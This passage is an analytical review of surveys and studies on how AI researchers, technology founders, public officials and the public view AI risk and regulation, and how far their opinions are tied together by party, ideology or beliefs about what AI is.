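For years, the best-known figures on researchers' fears came from AI Impacts, a research organization that has surveyed the field since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports its 2022 and 2023 surveys. The 2023 survey covered 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues, about 15% of those invited. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI able to outperform humans at every task would have extremely bad long-run effects, such as human extinction, and 38% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

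Many of the researchers took both good and bad outcomes seriously. Among the 68% who thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, nearly half still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. The researchers were also asked which speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future.

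| Preferred speed, 2023 | Share |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

Four in five researchers chose an answer within one step of the current speed, and there was no second peak at the cautious end. This distribution does not suggest a polarized profession, at least in 2023.

Several researchers objected to the survey's design in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many questions assumed the perspective of people who fear extinction. Respondents had to suppose for some questions that AI will eventually surpass humans at every task, which many researchers doubt. Tim van Erven, who took part and regretted it, complained that the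 questions did not specify how extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell noted that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Critics also pointed to funders connected with effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity's survival. O'Donovan and colleagues add that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as forecasters and hides their uncertainty.

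Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She writes that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress and offered payment so that people without strong views would take part. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit in protest at the questions on extinction. The median was also 5% among people who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. She argues that the survey is useful even if its forecasts are inaccurate, because people used to claim that nobody working in AI was worried.

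Grace's reply is convincing on self-selection, because the median stays the same without committed safety advocates. But if people who can hardly remember thinking about the subject give the same median as everyone else, many of the answers may be non-attitudes. Wording also had a large effect elsewhere in the survey. When asked for the year by which AI had a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task, researchers gave an average answer 17 years away. When asked instead for the probability by fixed dates, they gave answers that put the 50% point 34 years away. The 5% figure is better evidence that researchers don't rule out catastrophe than that they have a considered estimate of its probability.

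Grace in turn criticizes the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues for its lower response rate, for excluding a fifth of the completed responses and for not reporting any effort to measure bias in who replied. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge some self-selection. But the two surveys contradict each other less than this dispute suggests. When Grace and colleagues asked about 11 possible dangers, 86% of researchers thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other danger. Misinformation was also near the top of the 2024 list. A researcher can see a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about fake videos from day to day.

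### Newer evidence

AI has advanced a great deal since these surveys, and researchers may have become more cautious. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, only 35% preferred slower progress. The questions and samples differed, so the increase may be smaller than it looks. AI Impacts also ran a survey in 2024 with nearly the same questions as before, which would allow a better comparison, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon".

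*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on 272 international experts who rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. The experts judged that 18 of the risks had a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, a far lower bar than extinction. Delphi studies like this one usually show participants a summary of the group's answers between rounds. That can bring opinions closer together, so the final ratings are a poor measure of how much the experts initially disagreed.

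Interviews suggest that researchers at companies and universities may differ more on some questions than the earlier surveys found. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from both groups in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more skeptical that it would lead to explosive growth in AI's abilities. Researchers at leading AI companies may therefore expect AI to become more powerful than academics do, without fearing it less. More than 1,200 employees of such companies signed a July 2026 statement asking the US government to help build the means to slow development if necessary, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.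 The signatories were self-selected, but their number is a good reason not to treat the 14 skeptical industry staff interviewed by Field, Douglas and Krueger as typical.

### Values or predictions

Researchers who disagree about AI catastrophe might want different things, or want the same things but expect different futures. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) examined this in *Why They Disagree* by analyzing what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview program, between 2018 and 2026. The guests include AI researchers, company leaders and people from other fields.

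The team used language models to break each guest's argument into premises, including unstated ones. They classified each premise as a fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgment. They found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. They compared each optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker and looked for the premises that clashed. They called a clash a "root" disagreement if it did not depend on another clash.

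| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present or past fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgment | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions made up the small remainder. Speakers argued mostly about what will happen and what would cause it. They argued less about present facts or values than one would expect from how often they mentioned them. In one comparison, the AI researcher Yann LeCun was optimistic and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy was pessimistic, but both treated human extinction as unacceptable. They disagreed about whether AI would improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

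The method could detect disagreements about values. Value judgments accounted for a third of the clashes over whether AI companions are good for people, because speakers disagreed about what a real relationship is worth. Koçak and colleagues note that an experiment that brought opposing experts together for months also traced their disagreement about AI risk mainly to forecasts and causal models.

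Values may still play a larger part than this analysis suggests. A person who dislikes regulation may be quicker to accept a forecast that makes regulation unnecessary, and an analysis of stated arguments would record only the forecast. Koçak and colleagues say that they don't explain why speakers argue as they do. They also compared opinions about the risk, not about policy. Two researchers could agree on a 5% chance of extinction but disagree about whether faster medical progress is worth that risk, which is a dispute about values. Two human reviewers approved nearly all of a sample of 200 extracted arguments, but they checked how the models had represented the arguments, not how the models had classified the conflicts between them.

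The disagreement closely matches Field's clusters. The most common pessimistic argument was that a superintelligent system would pursue goals that have no place for humans. Optimists replied that nobody has a credible path to superintelligence in the near term, or that AI will lack dangerous drives because it is designed rather than evolved. Field used a short questionnaire and Koçak and colleagues used hours of conversation, so their agreement is better evidence than either study alone that beliefs about the nature of AI are central to the dispute.

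### Whether the clusters are an ideology

These findings fit Converse's idea of psychological constraint well, with a belief about what AI is as the general premise. Someone who sees AI as a tool has reason to expect that people can switch it off, to consider catastrophe unlikely and to want progress sooner. Someone who sees it as an agent that may resist control has reason to conclude the opposite. Some of these links also look stronger than the weak link between the public's worry about AI and its views on regulation, but the questions differed too much to show whether experts' beliefs are more constrained.

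All of Field's statements are about AI, whereas a left-right ideology would also connect opinions on taxes, schools and foreign policy. Neither Field nor O'Donovan and colleagues report their respondents' politics, so we can't tell whether the clusters line up with left and right. O'Donovan and colleagues mention a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and others that tested whether political ideology was connected to how scientists saw AI's risks and benefits. American party labels would be of limited use in such research, since only a quarter of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents worked in the United States.

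For now, researchers' opinions seem to be connected more by their views about what AI is than by ideology. A survey could fairly easily test whether something broader lies behind those views by asking the same researchers about nuclear power, genetically modified crops, business regulation and taxes. If those who consider AI a controllable tool were also consistently more relaxed about other technologies, their outlook would be general optimism about technology. If they also sided with one another on taxes, it would start to look like left-right ideology.

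Repeated surveys could also test for dynamic constraint. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the ninth wave of an expert panel, from May and June 2026, which asked for forecasts under different assumptions about the speed of AI progress. If experts who from one wave to the next came to expect faster progress also raised their estimates of the risk, that would show a stronger connection between their beliefs than any single survey can.

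## Surveys of technology leaders and public officials

AI researchers' opinions about risk seem to depend mostly on what they think AI is. Party or ideology might have more influence on the views of technology executives and policymakers, but the evidence on both groups is limited. The best survey of technology leaders covers their politics in detail but predates the debate about AI risk. Surveys of public officials do cover AI, but most of their respondents have little power over it.

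### What founders believed in 2017

*Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra 2018) surveyed founders and chief executives of technology companies in February 2017. The researchers drew a random sample from Crunchbase, a database of the industry, and 691 of the 4,245 people they contacted responded (16%). They excluded 88 who were neither US citizens nor residents. Most respondents were millionaires, and the median respondent's company had raised well over $1 million in venture capital. They also surveyed 1,152 campaign donors and 1,636 members of the public in the same week.

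Three quarters of the founders had supported Hillary Clinton for president in 2016, and 9% had supported Donald Trump. Their views on most issues were at least as liberal as those of ordinary Democrats. Nearly all (96%) supported same-sex marriage, 87% supported free trade agreements, 83% supported higher taxes on incomes over $1 million, and 82% supported universal health care, even if it meant raising taxes. But 82% also thought it was too hard to fire workers, and 70% opposed regulating Uber like a taxi company. They differed most from other Democrats on unions. Among founders, 74% wanted unions to have less influence, compared with 33% of Democrats in the public and 18% of Democratic donors. On regulation overall, the founders were closest to Republican donors.

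Only 24% of founders said they would like to live in a society where government provides nothing but defense and police, compared with 44% of ordinary Democrats and 63% of ordinary Republicans. Commentators nonetheless often call the founders' outlook libertarian.

The researchers also asked everyone to choose among four combinations of views. "Redistribute" means taxing the wealthy to fund social programs, and "regulate" means regulating business tightly.

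| Preferred combination | Founders | Democratic donors | Republican donors | Democrats in the public | Republicans in the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate and redistribute | 17.9% | 62.6% | 2.8% | 53.8% | 28.8% |
| Redistribute only | 60.1% | 34.7% | 20.9% | 36.3% | 34.5% |
| Regulate only | 2.8% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 6.0% | 9.3% |
| Neither | 19.3% | 1.5% | 74.7% | 3.9% | 27.4% |

These percentages are enough to calculate phi, the correlation between the two opinions. In an equal mix of Democratic and Republican donors, phi would be 0.52, close to the maximum of 0.58 that the group's overall percentages allow. In an equal mix of ordinary Democrats and Republicans, it would be only 0.18, with a maximum of 0.54. This contrast, on one of the oldest left-right disputes, matches the one Converse found between congressional candidates and the public.

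Among founders, phi between opinions on redistribution and regulation is just 0.10, with a ceiling of 0.27. Most founders hold the same combination of views, but those views show little constraint, meaning that a founder's opinion on one issue does little to predict their opinion on the other.

### Where the combination comes from

Broockman and colleagues attribute the combination to predispositions, general values that people apply to many issues, which is close to what Converse called psychological constraint. Founders scored low on racial resentment and on authoritarianism, which the researchers measured with questions about how to raise children. They scored high on cosmopolitanism, measured by items such as foreign travel and thinking of oneself as a citizen of the world. These values usually go with liberal views on social issues, redistribution and trade. But the founders also thought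 unusually well of markets and entrepreneurs, and preferred to have private organizations rather than the government run social programs. Someone with all these values can, without contradiction, want the government to leave businesses alone to create wealth and redistribute it afterward, a program neither party offers.

Self-interest could also explain the founders' views, so the researchers ran an experiment. They asked half of each sample whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares when demand is high, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on holidays. Among founders, 93% considered Uber's practice fair and 96% considered the florists' fair. Among the public, about 60% of both Democrats and Republicans considered the florists' practice unfair. Founders don't profit from florists' holiday prices, so this is good evidence that they approve of market pricing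 in general.

A second experiment gives more mixed results. Respondents rated from 1 to 4 how much they agreed that government regulation does more harm than good. The researchers randomly varied whether the statement referred to business in general, technology, finance or pharmaceuticals. Founders averaged 2.61 for business in general, 2.89 for technology and 2.11 for finance. Like founders, Democratic donors objected more to regulating technology than to regulating business in general.

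But ordinary Democrats averaged 2.58 for business in general, almost the same as founders, and 2.38 for finance, which means they were more hostile to regulating banks than founders were. Perhaps members of the public were readier to agree with whatever statement they saw. If that doesn't explain the result, founders probably differ from ordinary Democrats more in their view of labor rules and prices than in a dislike of regulation in general.

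A 2018 survey of Stanford students suggests that some of the founders' views predate their careers. Among computer science majors, 57% chose redistribution without tight regulation, compared with 39% of biology majors. Future self-interest might explain why the computer science students rejected tight regulation, but it would not explain why they wanted to tax the rich. Their views on unions were like those of other Democrats, so founders may learn to dislike unions by running companies.

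### What this predicts about AI

The survey did not ask about catastrophic risk. If founders applied the same values to AI, they would be more opposed than other Democrats to licensing AI companies or limiting the automation of jobs. They would also be fairly willing to tax the profits from AI and compensate people who lose work. Accelerationists would welcome the opposition to regulation, but support for taxes and compensation is more typical of the left.

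The closest thing to a direct test is a set of questions on whether regulation of particular industries should increase, stay the same or decrease. Broockman and colleagues scored the answers from 0 (increase) to 1 (decrease), with "stay the same" at 0.5. For self-driving cars, drones and internet data, their estimates imply an average of about 0.35 among founders and 0.25 among Democrats in the donor and public samples. The share of founders' answers favoring more regulation must therefore have exceeded the share favoring less by about 30 percentage points. Founders supported regulation less than other Democrats did, but they still leaned toward more of it for new technologies that can hurt people. Their opposition to taxi rules for Uber is therefore weak evidence that they would oppose safety testing of AI.

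Most of these founders also ran fairly small companies, and the researchers found them on a 2013 list. The heads of today's leading AI companies could think quite differently.

### After the shift toward Trump

Anyone with the founders' combination of views has to decide which of those views matter more when choosing a party. In *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians*, Malhotra (2023) described growing hostility between the industry and the Biden administration, which had sued Google under antitrust law. He guessed that technology elites were also moving right on newer issues such as Covid restrictions and free speech, but said he had no survey evidence. Founders could instead have switched parties without changing any of their opinions, by giving more weight to regulation.

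The well-known technology leaders who turned to Trump in 2024 don't seem to have been typical. Santa Clara County, which contains most of Silicon Valley, voted 68% to 28% for Kamala Harris, according to Fortune's *Tech bosses swing right* (2025). The county swung 8 points toward Trump, the same as California as a whole, though most voters there are not technology leaders.

Reilly Steel, writing for ProMarket, gives better evidence on executives. He estimated the ideology of 97,469 directors and executives at 9,005 American companies from their political donations. Conservatives fell from about half in 2001 to 35% in 2022, while liberals rose to 45%, and the technology industry moved considerably to the left. When he extended the analysis through 2024, the leftward movement had leveled off but not reversed. Chief executives were still the most conservative group, and the average donated dollar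 still went to the right. A few very rich donors who switch parties can therefore transform the industry's political influence even if the typical executive's views don't change.

One survey from this period did ask investors about AI. *Introduction: Uncovering the WHY behind VCs for Kamala* (Snyder, 2024) polled venture capitalists who had signed a pledge to support Harris. The survey had 225 respondents, and 30% of those who volunteered a party affiliation were Republicans or independents, according to Reuters' *Silicon Valley supporters want Harris to prioritize abortion rights, pro-tech policies*. Like the founders of 2017, they were liberal on taxes, and 81% wanted higher taxes on large estates. But 84% supported a federal ban on non-compete agreements, which stop employees from leaving for a rival, so they did not oppose every rule that protects workers.

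Nearly all respondents (97%) said that officials can't regulate technologies like AI and cryptocurrency effectively without knowing more about them. People could agree with that whether they want strict AI rules or none. Without a matching sample of investors who backed Trump, the survey can't show whether the two sides disagree about AI. The shift among prominent leaders is real, but neither Steel's figures nor Snyder's measure how worried technology leaders are about catastrophe or show whether that worry is related to their politics.

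### Employees and their employers

People who work for technology companies are further left than the people who run them. In a 2023 study, Niels Selling and Pontus Strimling compared American technology workers with employees in other sectors. Selling says in the Institute for Futures Studies' *Unique values among workers in tech* that only people in arts and entertainment were more liberal, and that no other sector was as hostile to the establishment, including mainstream media and the two-party system. Technology workers disproportionately supported the left-wing candidate Bernie Sanders in 2020, according to the institute's *Why AI is so alert to racism*.

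Technology leaders were less conservative than leaders in other sectors, but their employees were so liberal that the gap between them was the fourth largest among 18 sectors. Donations suggest the gap persisted through 2024. Workers at Meta, Alphabet and Apple overwhelmingly backed Democrats, while the chief executives of all three companies stood beside Trump at his inauguration, according to the Benton Institute's *Silicon Valley workers learn to worry about their politics*.

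Selling and Strimling traced the workers' outlook to their profession rather than their employers. But *Let that sink in*, by Be'ery, Epstein and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, used two international surveys and found that technology workers outside the United States tend to share the cultural liberalism of American ones, but not their economic views or their hostility to the establishment. If the nature of the work tied these opinions together, they should appear together in other countries too. Converse's explanation, that people pick up opinions in packages from those around them, fits these findings better.

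These studies measure general political views, and it isn't obvious what they imply about AI. People who distrust established power might want the government to restrain AI companies, or they might distrust the government too. Some employees of leading AI companies signed the July 2026 statement on slowing AI, which shows that they want more caution but not whether they are more left-wing than their colleagues.

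### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected local officials in April and May 2022, about six months before the release of ChatGPT, and 504 in May and June 2023, about six months after. CivicPulse, a nonprofit that surveys officials, sampled them at random from counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. Republicans made up 57% of the respondents and Democrats 36%. Different people responded in each wave, so the surveys can show changes in the group but not in individuals.

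The share agreeing that government should regulate AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The gap between the parties fell from 32 points to 16, but after adjusting for other differences and the number of tests, Hatz and colleagues could not rule out that it narrowed by chance.

They also asked whether 15 policies would benefit the country between 2025 and 2050. Each official saw only five, so each policy received about 340 answers across both years. Support was highest for stricter data privacy rules (80%), retraining for people at risk of losing jobs to automation (76%), and regulation to make sure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair (72%). Support was lowest for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, with 24% in favor and 58% against.

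Democrats were significantly more supportive of 13 of the 15 policies. The table gives some of the estimated gaps, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), along with the gap on the general question about regulation.

| Policy | Gap between Democrats and Republicans |
|---|---|
| Universal basic income | 1.7 |
| Higher corporate income tax | 1.3 |
| Stronger social safety net | 1.1 |
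| Rules for AI in parole and sentencing | 0.8 |
| Government regulation of AI in general | 0.7 |
| Rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair | 0.6 |
| Retraining for the unemployed | 0.6 |

Data privacy and a ban on police use of facial recognition were the only policies without a significant gap between the parties. Officials overall supported the data privacy policy, but more opposed the facial recognition ban than supported it. Because there were so few answers per policy, the parties could still differ moderately on either one.

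Party gaps were widest on taxes and welfare, which divided the parties long before AI. The gap on safety rules, which are more specific to AI, was about a third as large as the gap on basic income. One would expect this pattern if AI had no party cues of its own and officials relied on familiar positions wherever a policy resembled an old dispute.

Officials' expectations about AI's effects differed much less by party. Across 17 questions about those effects, on subjects from surveillance to the chance of a great power war, the parties had statistically significant differences only on physical health and quality of life, and both differences were small. Democratic and Republican officials mostly expected the same problems but disagreed about what government should do, whereas the podcast guests described earlier argued mainly about what AI would do.

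Many of these officials were not elites on AI in any useful sense. Fifty-four percent did not feel informed enough to make decisions about it, and 57% thought their local government was unlikely to have to make any in the next few years. Converse expected constraint to depend on knowledge of the subject, so his theory gives no strong reason to expect a township official's views on AI to be much better organized than a voter's.

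### State legislators and Congress

State legislators have power over AI policy, but researchers have surveyed few of them. In December 2021, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (*How New Issues Become Polarized*, 2026) emailed 7,355 legislators and got replies from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. They found broad support for AI policy in both parties, even for some of the more controversial kinds of regulation. They took many of their questions from O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues' study of public and expert opinion, so this is one of the few surveys of officials designed for comparison with the public. But with roughly 65 legislators from each party, the margin of error on the difference between the parties is about 17 points, so the survey could easily miss a partisan gap as large as the public's.

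Jacobson and colleagues think the early agreement was possible because AI did not yet belong to any policy area. Supporters could present a bill as a matter of, say, insurance pricing and avoid subjects on which the parties had fixed positions. Agreement became harder as AI became linked to subjects already associated with one party or the other, as lobbyists became better organized, and as lawmakers moved on to stronger rules.

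A newer poll of Ohio legislators did find a wide partisan gap. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports that 73% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans wanted the federal government to regulate AI. Only 40 legislators took part, and the percentages imply 11 of 15 Democrats and 7 of 25 Republicans. The true gap among similar legislators could be anywhere from about 17 to 74 points. The question also combined whether to regulate AI with which level of government should do it, and a Republican might prefer state regulation for reasons unrelated to AI. Many legislators had no view on more practical matters, such as whether students should use AI for schoolwork, on which 39% were undecided.

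The best available source on Congress is a journalist's database. For NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* (2026), Anusha Mathur sorted 256 members by their public statements and the bills they had proposed. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were generally positive about AI, and nearly 60% of the Democrats were generally critical. Fewer than 15% of each party held the opposite view. Members of both parties told her that a divide had opened, and one Democrat, Seth Magaziner, said that Trump's hands-off approach had set back cooperation.

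Mathur acknowledges that her method was subjective. She usually counted support for safeguards as criticism of AI. Democrats tend to favor regulation of most industries, so this choice builds part of the party difference into the measure. More than half of Congress is missing from the database, and members who have said little about AI probably have weaker or more mixed views. When she emailed members to check her work, so many Democratic offices objected to the word "critical" that she moved about a dozen members to "mixed". The database therefore records how members want to be seen as much as what they believe. Even so, only a very large error could produce a gap this wide if the parties did not differ.

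### Whether party predicts more among officials

If Converse is right, party should predict officials' views on AI better than it predicts the public's. The table compares the closest available measures. The correlations for the public assume parties of equal size.

| Group and year | Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Correlation with party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 50% | .01 |
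| Public, 2026 | Regulate AI more strictly | 80% | 61% | .21 |
| Local officials, 2022 | Government should regulate AI | 75% | 43% | .32 |
| Local officials, 2023 | Government should regulate AI | 84% | 68% | .18 |
| Ohio legislators, 2026 | Federal government should regulate AI | 73% | 28% | .44 |
| Congress, 2026 | Generally critical of AI | Nearly 60% | Under 15% | About .45 |

The first row comes from Pew Research Center (2025) and the second from the Reuters/Ipsos poll described earlier. Party was a slightly worse predictor among local officials in 2023 than among registered voters in 2026. Among members of Congress, it explained about 20% of the variance, compared with 4% among those voters. The contrast with the public is even greater for general attitudes to AI, on which ordinary Democrats and Republicans hardly differed in Pew's survey.

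This is the order the theory predicts, with the widest gaps among the officials who deal most with national politics. But the figures for higher office are also the newest, and come from the smallest sample and the least rigorous method. The parties' leaders took clearer positions between 2023 and 2026, so local officials might now be as divided as Congress, or they might have stayed closer to the voters. A convincing test would require asking all these groups the same questions in the same month.

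Party probably predicts AI views better in Congress than among the public, but this has not been shown for officials in general. These figures all come from the United States. Legislators could well divide differently in Britain, where left and right support regulation equally.

Even the gap in Congress would create only modest constraint by itself. If party is the only thing connecting two opinions, the correlation between them is the product of their correlations with party. Two opinions that each correlate with party at .45 would correlate with each other at only about .20, less than the average of .53 that Converse found among congressional candidates on domestic issues. A legislator's view of catastrophic risk would predict her views on licensing or the pace of development well only if something besides party connected them, such as a belief about whether people can control AI.

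## The same questions put to experts and the public

Most comparisons between elites and the public use separate surveys, so differences in the answers may come only from differences in the questions. A few researchers have asked AI experts and ordinary adults identical questions about AI. This is the fairest test available, because if the experts' answers are more consistent from one question to the next, different wording can't be the reason.

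However, most of these researchers wanted to know which group was more hopeful or more worried, so they reported averages in more detail than correlations.

### More benefit, about the same risk

The fullest comparison is in a doctoral dissertation, *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022). In March and April 2022, Bao emailed 29,655 US-based researchers who had written AI papers and got 2,352 usable replies (8%), most from university faculty. The scientists rated how likely AI was to bring about each of ten outcomes, from 1 ("not at all likely") to 7 ("certain"). Bao and colleagues had asked the American public the same questions in early 2020, in the survey that produced the five segments described earlier. The table gives the average ratings for the eight outcomes that Bao later used to classify the scientists.

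| How likely AI is to | Scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Improve individuals' health | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Strengthen the US economy | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| Help fight terrorism | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Increase national security | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Give some people too much power | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Displace workers | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Threaten personal liberties | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Worsen inequality | 4.5 | 4.3 |

Scientists averaged 5.0 across the four benefits and the public about 4.0, but both groups averaged about 4.8 across the four risks. None of the questions was about catastrophe, so the two groups could still differ on that.

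Bao then ran a latent class analysis on the scientists' answers and compared the classes with the public's.

| View of AI | Scientists, 2022 | Public, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| High risks and high benefits | 41% | 28.5% |
| High risks and low benefits | 21% | 33.3% |
| Low risks and high benefits | 23% | No such class |
| Slightly more benefits than risks | No such class | 24.0% |
| Medium risks and benefits | 9% | 7.5% |
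| Low risks and low benefits | 6% | 6.6% |

The two classes that see high risks make up 62% of each group. About two thirds of the scientists in these classes also expect large benefits, compared with fewer than half of the public in them. Bao stresses that the public had no class of outright supporters, though a quarter of the public leaned the same way more mildly.

A difference in averages could produce most of what looks like a difference in how beliefs are organized. Suppose benefit ratings in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and anyone above 4.5 counts as expecting high benefits. If the average is 4.0 for the public and 5.0 for scientists, 31% of the public and 69% of scientists would expect high benefits. The actual shares in the high-benefit classes were 28.5% and 64%. A one-point shift in everyone's ratings, with no change in how opinions relate to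 each other, therefore comes close to the observed result.

The two sets of classes also match only loosely. Bao analyzed the samples separately, so it is hard to be sure that a label means the same thing in both. Bao suggests that future researchers pool the samples. The surveys were two years apart, and both predate ChatGPT.

The dissertation contains some evidence of constraint among the scientists. The four benefit ratings form a scale with a reliability of .81, and the four risk ratings form one with a reliability of .77. These reliabilities imply average correlations of about .52 among the benefit ratings and .46 among the risk ratings. But expected risk and expected benefit were nearly unrelated. A scientist who thinks AI will help the economy probably also thinks it will help national security, but may or may not fear for personal liberties.

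A correlation of .52 is close to the .53 that Converse found among candidates on domestic issues. But four benefits of one technology are much more alike than housing, schools and jobs, so high correlations are less impressive here. Bao compares the two groups' averages and classes but not these correlations, which might be just as high among the public.

### What politics predicts among scientists

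The scientists rated their own ideology on two five-point scales, where 1 was the most liberal, and averaged 2.2 on social issues and 2.6 on economic issues. More conservative scientists expected somewhat more benefit from AI and somewhat less risk. Judging by the published coefficients, the two scales together account for only about 3% of the variance in expected benefit and 2.5% in expected risk, holding the other measured factors constant. In the surveys by Walter and colleagues, ideology explained 2 to 7% of the variance in the public's ratings of AI scientists, so it does not seem to predict experts' views any better than the public's.

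The scientists who saw high risks and low benefits were the most liberal class, averaging 1.8 on social issues. Those who saw low risks and high benefits averaged 2.4, still on the liberal side of the midpoint, so much of the disagreement is among liberals.

The direction of the relationship is more surprising. In a 2021 survey of the public by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, conservatives expected less benefit from AI than liberals did and were more hesitant about its use. In Bao's survey of scientists a year later, conservatives expected more benefit than liberals did. The same president was in office for both surveys, so a change of administration can't explain the reversal. If experts applied the same ideology as the public but more consistently, the relationship should be stronger among experts but have the same direction.

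Two other factors predicted the scientists' views better than either ideology scale. Scientists who believed most firmly that science is the best way to gain reliable knowledge expected more benefit (a standardized coefficient of .22, against .10 for each ideology scale), and those who followed political news closely expected more risk (.16). Among the public, people who followed political news much more than science news tended to be skeptical of AI.

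Scientists' views of AI's risks and benefits were also linked to their views on policy. They rated their agreement, from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree), with the statement that advancing AI quickly matters more than protecting society from unknown risks. The average was 2.7 in the most supportive class, 2.3 in the class that saw high risks and high benefits, and 1.8 in the most skeptical class. Even the most supportive class leaned toward disagreeing. If the answers had a standard deviation of about 1, class membership would explain roughly 8% of the variance, a modest link.

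### Four cultural values and a model of their effects

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues looked for outlooks that might organize opinion on AI better than left-right ideology. In April and May 2021 they surveyed 3,524 US adults, recruited online to match the population on age, gender, race and region, and 425 students finishing an AI course in Georgia Tech's online master's programs. Both groups read the same definition of AI and short descriptions of six uses, each with an argument for and against.

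The researchers measured each of four values with four statements. Individualists think people should look after themselves without help or interference from society. Egalitarians want more equality between groups that differ in race, gender, wealth or power. Risk-averse people avoid small risks even when that means giving up larger benefits, and techno-skeptics are uneasy about new technology and its developers' motives. Respondents then said whether AI would benefit them and society, and whether they supported its use, its "careful management" and government regulation of it.

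The researchers connected these answers using a structural equation model, a set of linked regressions that also accounts for measurement error.

1. The model treats each value as something hidden that the four statements measure imperfectly. It estimates the value from what the four answers have in common.
2. The researchers decide which factors may influence which others. Here, values and personal characteristics, including political orientation, could affect support directly, or could affect perceived benefit, which then affected support.
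3. The computer chooses the strength of each path so that the correlations the model implies come as close as possible to those in the data.
4. The researchers remove a set of paths and repeat the estimation. If the fit becomes much worse, the paths were doing useful work.

The total effect of a value on support is then

total effect = direct effect + (effect of value on perceived benefit × effect of perceived benefit on support)

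For example, if individualism raised perceived benefit by 0.4 and each unit of perceived benefit raised support by 0.5, its indirect effect on support would be 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2.

Removing the four values made the model fit much worse. The table shows how much of the variation in the public's opinions the model explained with and without these values.

| Opinion | With the values | Without the values |
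|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit the respondent | 27% | 13% |
| AI will benefit society | 26% | 11% |
| Support for using AI | 47% | 46% |
| Support for careful management | 24% | 9% |
| Support for government regulation | 20% | 8% |

The values have little separate effect on support for using AI because much of their influence comes through perceived benefit. Perceived benefit had little effect on support for regulation, while political orientation and individualism had more. People who think AI will help them are therefore not much less likely to want it regulated. Individualism, as the researchers define it, includes a preference for limited government, so opinion on regulating AI partly reflects an old left-right dispute about the role of government.

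The steps can't show that values come first, because the researchers assumed it. A model with some of the arrows reversed could fit the same correlations equally well. The researchers also kept only positively worded statements, because the negatively worded ones had been unreliable in pilot surveys, so someone who agrees with almost anything would score high on all the values and also seem to like AI. This might help explain why egalitarians and risk-averse people were unexpectedly favorable to AI, although most results changed little when the researchers left out inattentive respondents.

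### Where the students drew more distinctions

There were too few students for the full model, so O'Shaughnessy and colleagues used simpler regressions to compare how the values related to support for using AI. Among both students and the public, individualists tended to be more supportive and techno-skeptics less so. The groups differed on particular uses. Egalitarianism went with more support for AI weapons among the public but less among the students, and risk aversion showed the same pattern for personalized recommendations. The researchers had not planned this part of the analysis, and with so many combinations of values and uses, some differences could be due to chance.

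The gaps in average opinion are much firmer. All of these are on five-point scales.

| Opinion | Students compared with the public |
|---|---|
| Support for using AI | 1.17 higher |
| AI will benefit the respondent | 1.04 higher |
| AI will benefit society | 0.82 higher |
| Self-driving cars will benefit society | 1.29 higher |
| Recommendation systems benefit society | 0.16 lower |
| Support for careful management | 0.28 higher |
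| Support for government regulation | No clear difference (0.02) |

Students were 0.76 points more positive about the effect on society of automating work, the subject on which Borwein and colleagues found the public divided into classes. People who work with AI have a low opinion of recommendation systems, which make the industry a lot of money, so the difference probably isn't explained entirely by their persuading themselves that AI does good.

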